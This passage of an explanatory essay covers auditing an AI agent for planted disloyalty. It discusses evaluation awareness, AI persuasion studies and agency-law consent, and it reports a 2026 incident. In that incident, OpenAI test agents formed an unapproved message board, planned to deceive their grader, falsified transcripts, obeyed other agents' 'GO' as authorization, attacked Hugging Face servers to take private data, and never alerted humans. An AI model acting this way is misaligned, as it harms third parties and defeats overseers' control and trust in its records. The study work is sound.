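Suppose she then gives the snapshot and the returning agent the conflict test that changes only which supplier the coalition supports. These are invented results, with 100 decisions in each case:

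| Agent | Picks the supplier when the coalition supports it | Picks it when the coalition supports another |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 27% | 25% |
| Returning agent | 40% | 25% |

The coalition's support raises the returning agent's rate by 15 points and the snapshot's by two, so the stay appears to have added 13 points to the effect of that support. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. With the same percentages from 400 decisions in each case, chance would produce such a gap about one time in 250.

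Even a real gap could have an innocent explanation. The agent may have learned that the coalition checks suppliers carefully, which would make the coalition's support useful evidence of quality. Mara could rule out this explanation by stating in the test that the coalition supports the supplier only because it receives a commission. An agent that serves her should then give that support no weight.

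Mara could also pose as a member of the coalition. An agent that follows a beneficiary's instructions has to recognize the beneficiary, perhaps by a password or by what the person knows, and the post on secret loyalties points out that an auditor can exploit this. Mara could send her agent two messages asking for the highest price she would pay, one apparently from a coalition member and the other from a stranger. The agent may have good reason to trust a member about tariffs, but it should not give that price to either sender.

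The list of members doesn't cover every possible planted aim. Someone outside the coalition could have paid a member to influence the others, and some planted aims have no beneficiary, such as the love of whales that spread among coding agents. A preference could also extend to anyone who resembles the beneficiary. One of Lamerton and Roger's models showed its loyalty in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended beneficiary. If Mara compared a coalition member only with very similar outsiders, she could miss a preference that extended to all of them.

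### What a clean result is worth

How much a passed test should reassure Mara depends on how many disloyal agents would have failed it. Suppose 10% of returning agents are disloyal, and an audit catches 17% of those and never accuses a loyal one. Of 1,000 returning agents, 100 are disloyal. The audit catches 17 of them, and the other 83 pass together with all 900 loyal agents. The probability that an agent is disloyal after passing is

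83 / (83 + 900) ≈ 8.4%

A pass therefore reduces the probability of disloyalty only from 10% to 8.4%. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the audit, again assuming that 10% of agents are disloyal.

| Disloyal agents caught | Loyal agents accused | Probability of disloyalty after a pass | After an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 8.4% | 100% |
| 17% | 5% | 8.8% | 27% |
| 58% | 5% | 4.7% | 56% |
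| 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |

The 17% comes from Lamerton and Roger's best result with a known beneficiary, where it was the share of one disloyal model's answers that revealed the loyalty. Nobody knows what share of disloyal returning agents an audit would catch. The two rates can differ widely because an auditor can ask one model many questions. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, an auditor who asked 30 questions would miss it only about 0.4% of the time.

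Repeating the test helps less if some disloyal agents never reveal their loyalty in this kind of test. If half of them never do, the probability that an agent is disloyal after passing every time would not fall below about 5.3%, however often Mara repeated the test. To reduce it further, she would need another kind of evidence, such as a comparison of weights or a check of the agent's memory.

### Agents that recognize tests

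An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, which is the problem behind Santos-Grueiro's theorem. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness, and there is now a lot of evidence that current models have it.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming before acting. In tests, covert actions such as withholding relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognize tests may have affected these results. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

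Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The tools found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether recognizing tests made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

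One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

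Models can also behave worse in tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. References to being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The models respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

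The explanation may be that the models misunderstood the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behavior. Test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test had some value for comparing models.

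Other evidence suggests that many models recognize tests but don't change their behavior much in response. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could use the models' internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, though not perfectly. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed more than a 1% difference in how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. It also cites a 2026 finding that saying it is in a test has little effect on a model's behavior. These results may not apply to the newest models, and a planted disloyalty could give an agent a reason to act differently in tests even if it otherwise wouldn't.

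Swapping the beneficiary solves part of this problem. If recognizing a test makes Mara's agent more cautious in general, it will be more cautious whichever supplier the coalition supports, and the comparison will still be fair. But if the agent hides its preference whenever it recognizes a test, it will treat all suppliers alike and pass. A loyal agent could also fail if it misjudges the test's purpose. It might think, for example, that the statement about the coalition's commission was there to test whether it would honor an agreement with the coalition.

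More realistic tests should help, and Mara could build them from her agent's real contracts and messages. The agent may still recognize them as tests, however. Infobae describes OpenAI's warning that models can recognize a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tool responses contain inconsistencies. Mara could instead introduce a conflict into the agent's normal work, for example by asking a supplier she trusts to make a real offer, so that the agent faces a real choice. Requiring her approval before any contract is final would let her prevent a bad one.

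Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its awareness of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because they had trained the model themselves, they knew what it was hiding and could check that the adjustment worked. Mara could not check this for her own agent, but she could ask whoever runs the test to report how often the agent seemed to recognize it, and give a pass less weight if that was common.

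## Evidence on whether a principal's approval can settle the matter

A behavioral test can miss a planted disloyalty, especially if the agent recognizes the test. Mara might therefore prefer to decide for herself whether she is happy with the returned agent. The endorsement standard lets her do this if she is suitably informed. Whether she is depends on when she decides, what she knows by then and who has been trying to persuade her.

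### When Mara gives her approval

Before the agent leaves, Mara could give it a mandate that permits some kinds of change. For example, the mandate could let it revise its estimate of what she wants based on her own remarks, but not let it give weight to other members' interests. At this point the coalition has had no chance to influence her through the agent, but she can't foresee everything the agent will learn.

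The principal could also approve of the agent when it returns. She can then see the new contract, but she may know only what the agent tells her about the reasons for it. Or she could wait until she has checked the facts, heard from somebody else and thought it over. This takes more effort, and the agent may keep influencing her in the meantime.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) mentions several things an AI system could aim to follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences her behavior reveals and her informed preferences. For Mara, these could differ. She might tell her agent to pick the cheapest supplier, be pleased when it picks a more expensive one that protects her data, and then object when she learns that the coalition earns a commission. The endorsement standard gives priority to her objection, because it is the only one of the three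 responses she reached with the relevant facts.

### Why her view should count

The agent's job is to serve what Mara wants, which may have changed since she saved the snapshot. Suppose a shop leaked her address while the agent was away, and she now cares about privacy for the first time. The snapshot would still pick the cheapest supplier, so a returning agent that had noticed the change would serve her better. Mara is the best person to confirm that she has changed her mind.

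*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that each person has to discover her own values. An AI system that substitutes its own judgments may therefore disempower her even if it means well. An auditor who overruled Mara's considered view of her own electricity contract could disempower her in the same way.

Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents is an early version of this idea in AI research. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that takes the action it predicts its operator would rate highest "upon reflection". Christiano suggested a few hours of reflection, because much longer might change the operator's priorities in surprising ways. The agent is supposed to predict the operator's judgment without trying to influence it.

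A planted belief could still mislead such an agent. If another household's agent forged a remark from Mara about privacy, her agent would predict that she would approve of the more expensive supplier. Asking Mara herself could correct this, as long as she learned that the choice rested on a remark she never made.

Christiano also recognized that a person may rate an action highly because she doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximizes her ratings might look for such actions. The main objection to endorsement is therefore that the agent may have helped produce the approval that is supposed to show its loyalty.

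### How people rate conversations that could mislead them

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models classified and summarized the conversations. A small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks:

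- Reality distortion: the conversation could give the user false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion: the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant.
- Action distortion: the user leaves decisions that depend on her values to the assistant, for example by sending a partner messages it wrote.

In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human one.

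Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret something may not go back and tell the assistant.

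To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when the user had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average when the conversation showed that the user's actions or values had become distorted because the user had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted a value from it. Users in those conversations often expressed regret.

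People therefore seem to disapprove only once they recognize a problem. If Mara objects to what her agent has become, that is a good reason to investigate, but she may be satisfied just because she hasn't noticed anything wrong.

The evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Most of the conversations carried only a risk of harm, and nobody had set up the assistant to serve a hidden beneficiary. Reality distortion most often occurred because the assistant agreed too readily with what users already believed, rather than because it invented facts. Mara's agent could similarly win her approval by praising her concern for privacy, without telling her anything false about the supplier.

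### Moral learning and distorted values

Sharma and colleagues also needed a rule for when a change in someone's values counts as a distortion, since people can learn from a conversation. Their rule requires that the user adopted a value or moral stance from the assistant and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the assistant's influence.

By contrast, they count a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the assistant's view, integrates it and feels that the result represents her own values. A user who pushes back and concludes "I've decided" is more likely to have learned something than one who says "you convinced me". They also accept a new value judgment that follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake.

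This is close to an endorsement standard for people. Like Christman's test, it depends on the person's attitude to how she changed. If Mara thought carefully about the leak of her address and now cares about privacy, she has learned something. But if she says her agent talked her into it and she wishes it hadn't, the agent has distorted her values.

The hard case is an agent that sends Mara articles favoring the coalition for a year, until she sincerely prefers its suppliers. She has no regrets, so the rule would not count this as distortion. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that someone may take years to recognize one. The rule makes sense for classifying transcripts, where guessing at hidden harm would produce many false accusations, but it would not help Mara detect manipulation that worked too well for her to regret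 it.

### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

Large experiments on political opinions suggest that AI systems can substantially change what people think, so Mara has reason to worry that her agent could shape her approval.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. After conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, agreement was typically 9.4 points higher than in a control group.

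The models persuaded people best when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. Across the persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

More persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions estimated to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a by-product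 of making so many claims.

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In one test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

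An earlier experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found no such advantage. The videos did slightly better on one of the two measures. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the models and the human competition were both different. The earlier result shouldn't reassure Mara much, because a coalition could also send her a video.

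The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people mostly couldn't tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Many participants who changed their minds may have learned something true and relevant rather than been manipulated, and Mara could come to value privacy in the same way. The size of a change in opinion does not show whether it came from learning or distortion. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, Mara's approval after a long explanation from her agent is weak evidence that the explanation was right. Suppose 10% of returning agents are disloyal, and she would approve of 90% of loyal ones and 80% of disloyal ones. Her approval would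 then reduce the probability of disloyalty only from 10% to 9%.

A delay might help. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 ones, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But these participants talked with strangers about politics, usually briefly, whereas Mara's agent could repeat its case every week. The experiments don't show whether the effect would fade despite that repetition, or whether she would trust a familiar agent more than the participants trusted a stranger.

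### What agency law counts as informed approval

Courts have long had to decide when a principal's approval is good enough. Consent excuses conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty. Ratification makes an act binding on the principal even though the agent had no authority for it at the time. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, covers consent in section 8.06 and the knowledge required for ratification in section 4.06. It defines an agent as a person, so it may not apply directly to software, but Mara could still borrow its detailed standard.

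According to the law firm Locke Lord (2018), ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts, unless she chose to ratify anyway. In the case it describes, *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (Justia, 2018), a company had sent text messages that broke a consumer protection law. The Ninth Circuit held that the marketing firm the company worked for had not ratified the messages, because the firm did not know about the violation or about anything that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The court's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" and full knowledge of the relevant events.

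By this standard, Mara has not effectively approved the new supplier if she doesn't know about the coalition's commission. She could still accept the agent without knowing everything, but only if she realized she was taking that risk. If every household in the coalition came back with the same supplier, she might have enough reason for suspicion that she could no longer claim ignorance.

Approval must also be specific. DeMott's *Ratification* describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money, but the court held that his actions didn't clearly amount to ratification. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, concludes that consent must be to something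 specific. Similarly, if Mara pays the new supplier's bills, that doesn't mean she accepts how her agent chose the supplier.

Mara may keep the contract and still reject the agent. DeMott points out that a principal sometimes ratifies an act only because undoing it would cost more, so the law tends to limit how far ratification clears the agent. If leaving the supplier early would cost Mara £200, she might sensibly stay with the supplier but stop using an agent that favors the coalition.

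### What the agent would have to disclose

Whether a principal's consent settles the matter depends largely on how the agent obtained it. Under section 8.06, as printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the material facts, meaning those it knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It may leave out only what the principal already knows or has said she doesn't want to know. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, full disclosure followed by "knowing and uncoerced assent" in effect cleanses an otherwise disloyal act.

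Other sections list what loyalty forbids without consent, and they suggest what Mara's agent should report when it returns:

- whether it acted for anyone else, including the supplier, in choosing her contract;
- any benefit it received from other members, such as access to their data in exchange for supporting their favorite supplier;
- any confidential information it gave them, such as the highest price she would pay;
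- where it got its evidence that she values privacy, and which suppliers it rejected;
- the coalition's commission, and any instruction it saved to memory during the stay.

Mara should ask about each item separately, because the agents in AE Studio's trials rarely volunteered that they had leaked a secret but admitted it when asked.

This works only for facts the agent can discover. It can read its messages and memory files, but it can't inspect its own weights to see what they do. Suppose somebody used training to plant a £2 bonus for the coalition's supplier. The supplier may simply seem better to the agent, which would then give privacy and good service as its reasons. Kenton and colleagues warned that asking an AI system what it is trying to do is not enough, because nobody knows whether to trust the answer. Here the answer could be wrong even if the agent didn't mean to deceive her.

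The two legal rules seem to treat this case differently. Under section 8.06, the duty to disclose depends on what the agent knew or should have known, so an agent that had no means of discovering its own bias might satisfy it. Ratification depends on what Mara knew, and she would still be missing a material fact. The ratification rule suits her better, because a hidden bias harms her just as much when the agent is unaware of it.

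The agent has reason to know that a stay in a coalition could have changed it. It could at least tell Mara this and give her a complete record of the stay. Somebody else would then have to look for the bias with model diffing or a conflict test. Mara's approval can't replace these tests if she needs their results to be suitably informed.

### Criteria written in advance

Mara could protect her judgment by writing down what she wants before the agent leaves. She might record how much extra she would pay for privacy, what the agent may learn from others, and whose interests it must ignore. When it returns, she could compare its choices with these notes before listening to its explanation.

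Researchers measured persuasion similarly, by asking participants for their opinions before the conversation. They also had a control group, which Mara lacks. If she wrote that privacy was worth £2 a month and now thinks it is worth £10, her notes would show that her view had changed but not whether her agent was responsible.

The law gives some guidance on how specific the criteria should be. DeMott explains that a principal can authorize an agent in very general terms, but that consent to what would otherwise be disloyal must at least identify the type of transaction. Mara can therefore tell her agent to learn whatever helps it serve her, but an instruction to accept any change the coalition suggests would be too open-ended to count as consent to disloyalty. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal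 would no longer agree. If Mara's wishes changed after the leak of her address, her agent should ask for new instructions rather than rely on the old ones.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a related test for chat assistants. Language models play users who state an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and face a choice between it and a conventional benefit such as money. The test measures whether the assistant respects the stated value or steers the user towards the benefit. Among the 25 models tested, Anthropic's did best at supporting users' agency overall but worst on this measure.

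Mara could run such a test on both the snapshot and the returning agent, using her written criteria as the stated values. It would be a warning if the returning agent steered her away from those criteria more often, and usually towards the coalition's supplier. The original test used simulated users and another model to score the answers, so it measured what assistants said, not whether anybody's values changed.

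### Blind comparison

Mara could also compare the agents' decisions without knowing which agent made them. Someone else would give the snapshot and the returning agent the same requests, remove the agents' names and explanations, and show her each pair of decisions in random order. She would see the facts about each option, such as its price and its policy on selling data.

Suppose the principal judges 40 pairs of decisions and prefers the returning agent's decision in 26. If she had no real preference, she would choose that agent's decision at least 26 times only about 4% of the time. The result would be fairly good evidence that she likes the agent's decisions better, and persuasion by the agent could not explain it unless the agent had already influenced her.

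She could then read the explanations and choose again. If she chose the returning agent's decision in many more pairs than before, its explanations would have persuaded her. Someone independent could check whether the explanations were true and whether they left out anything important.

A fair blind comparison can still favor a disloyal agent. In the earlier supplier example, suppose privacy really is worth £10 a month to Mara. The table subtracts that amount from the price of each supplier that protects her data.

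| Supplier | Monthly price | Cost after allowing for privacy | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £60 | £60 | Snapshot |
| Y | £66 | £56 | Returning agent with a genuine remark and a planted bonus |
| W | £65 | £55 | Snapshot given the genuine remark |

Mara prefers Y, the returning agent's choice, to X, the old snapshot's choice, so she approves of the returning agent. It has served her better than the snapshot because it has learned that she values privacy, but its bonus for the coalition costs her £1 a month. She would discover that cost only by comparing Y with W, which the snapshot picks once it has the same information about her. The returning agent should therefore be compared with the informed copy from the replay test as well as with the old snapshot.

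An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that attractive but harmful answers can still win approval when names are removed. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to bring out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The model that classified the answers was unreliable in some cases, so a small effect could have been missed. Still, if Mara's blind judgments resembled the preference model's, they would not reliably screen out such answers either. She has a better chance with electricity contracts, where she can compare prices and terms.

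### An independent adviser

An adviser with no connection to the coalition could check the agent's claims and argue the other side. For example, the adviser might tell Mara that W offers the same privacy as Y for a pound less, which her agent has no reason to mention if it favors Y. She should choose the adviser herself and make sure it receives the full record of the stay, because an adviser relying on the agent's summary would miss whatever the summary left out.

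Kenton and colleagues describe an earlier proposal of this kind, called debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. By 2021, researchers had tried it only on toy problems. More recently, in the simulated social networks described earlier, two opposing persuaders left the average opinion close to where it started, but the listeners were AI agents. In the large experiments with people, each participant talked with one persuader and heard no reply from the other side, so the results don't show how much an adviser would have helped.

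If the adviser is an AI system, it could also persuade Mara of something false. She could reduce this risk by limiting how much either side may write. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system that usually wrote almost 300 words at once to about the debaters' length and speed, around 50 words in a minute and a half. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points and left it about as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it. It could still change people's minds, but with a short list of claims, Mara and her adviser would have a realistic chance of checking every one before she decided.

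## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

An adviser can check an agent's claims only if there is a reliable record of what the agent did. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents joined a group that their operator had not approved, and investigators later read their messages, actions and recorded reasoning. The case shows how real agents changed inside a group, and how reliable their records were afterwards.

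OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

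Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the group. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of them noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in which agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and took private data.

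Wijk and two colleagues investigated on site at OpenAI for six days. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research.

Unlike the members of Mara's coalition, the agents in this group all had the same operator. But each agent had its own assignment, with a rule against using any other route to the flag, and the group soon had aims that conflicted with those instructions.

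### How joining changed the agents' work

The agents quickly found a way to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. The group therefore spent much of its effort looking for a way to deceive the grader that would work for agents with many different tasks.

OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. The mistake spread as agents warned newcomers that the grader was strict. Like a planted belief, it drew agents into other agents' projects, but the agents that passed it on believed it. If Mara looked only for lies in the coalition's messages, she would miss this kind of error.

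One agent became the main organizer and sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided among others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the organizer. Participation in the attack on Hugging Face grew even faster, rising from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after an agent found a way, early on July 11, to read files on the company's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that had noticed the change in its own work: "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

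The group was not responsible for everything its members did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those with impossible tasks and large computing budgets were the most likely to find the board. Many were already looking for ways to cheat before they joined, and joining gave them a common target and the means to attack it.

### Why agents joined and took risks

An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Most agents had several.

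| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computing access for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

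Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, nearly all the agents thought the attack might help with their own tasks, so joining it is weak evidence of loyalty to the group.

Better evidence comes from cases where the two interests conflicted, as in a conflict test. Some experiments would give the group useful information but probably ruin the experimenter's own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget worried about giving up its own chance of success, but agreed after others told it to sacrifice itself. Another promised to help, then tried to delay. A fellow agent told the delaying agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The delaying agent seems to have gone ahead, citing fairness among its reasons.

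These two agents thought the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they seemed to have little to lose by the sacrifice. But the agent that had first proposed one of these experiments withdrew from it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own task too high. An agent would behave this way if it gave the group's interests some weight, but less than its own task. The agent with a small planted bonus for the coalition's supplier is similar. It would side with Mara whenever the stakes for her were high, but could still cost her money in many small decisions.

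Nobody seems to have planted this willingness to help. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might explain the willingness. If so, a snapshot of the agents from before they joined would already have had it.

### Agents that hesitated or refused

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI describes another that paused because its instructions did not cover real outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorization and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give permission. Mara's agent could make the same mistake if it treated a message from a coalition member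 as an instruction from her.

A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognized malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes two more that saw what was happening on the board and decided not to take part, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the total number of agents that refused. Of the 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack, fewer than about 50 stayed out of it, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

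The group also had some limits. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had also found the leaked Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files on the servers. A single objection is therefore weak evidence about an agent's wider conduct. If Mara learned that her agent had refused an improper request in the coalition, she would still need to know what it had agreed to.

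No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. Mara could give her agent a private way to contact her during its stay and explicit instructions on when to use it.

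### Knowledge and loyalty in the same notes

The agents learned many true and useful things from messages on the board, such as which tasks were impossible and how parts of the testing system worked. The same messages were also the source of their loyalty to other agents. They learned to wait when another agent announced a hold, to respect vetoes and to think of other agents as a collective with a claim on their help.

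They could also pass to a newcomer together. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor, thanked it and took over the work. It became the main organizer.

The notes were probably not the only influence on the newcomer, since it could read the board for itself. But notes could have a similar effect if Mara gave everything her agent had written in the coalition to a copy of her snapshot. The findings would save the copy from repeating work, but the list of projects could give it the coalition's aims. Checking the agent's notes for accuracy would not prevent this, because a plan is neither true nor false. She would have to remove the plans as well as the false statements.

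The isolated computers the agents worked on occasionally reset, which partially restored some agents to an earlier state. Their memory went back to an earlier point, but their messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Others started saving copies of their notes on the board so they could recover them after a reset. An agent restored this way could return to the group's work as soon as it read the board again.

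Material on the board also outlasted the agents that posted it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the software store.

### Records that agents had altered

The agents expected the grader to read a transcript of their actions, so many wanted to change what the grader would see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified actions or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%.

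All the falsifications found were small, easy-to-spot tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader rather than people. But the search missed some known cases, so the true number is probably higher, and more skillful changes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use, although the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts.

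An agent's own record may therefore fail to establish provenance, just as a forged training history can. The operator's copy would be better evidence only if the agent could not influence what went into it.

Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. Resets erased an estimated 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, and other transcripts ended early. An agent that had lost part of its memory could give an honest but incomplete account of its stay.

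The investigators traced messages to the agents that had written them by comparing the board with the agents' transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Mara could likewise compare her agent's record with the coalition's message log, preferably using copies that neither the agent nor the other members could edit. A message that appeared in only one record would be worth investigating.

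After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Even with a complete record, investigators need a reliable way to analyze it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. An AI adviser that read the returning agent's transcripts could similarly accept the agent's reasons too easily.

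### No agent came back

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Nobody tested whose interests an agent would serve on a new assignment after it had left the group. The case therefore can't show whether an agent's loyalty to its peers would have lasted, or whether correcting its false beliefs would have been enough to restore the agent.

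The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI to answer did not include how the behavior had developed in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They could read transcripts covering an estimated 90% or more of the activity on the board, so the evidence is much better for what the agents did than for why they were disposed to do it.

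The agents' instructions may have mattered a lot. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers. An agent might behave well under Mara's usual instructions and badly under others, so a return to good behavior would not prove that its disposition had changed.

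### Contact with other agents during training

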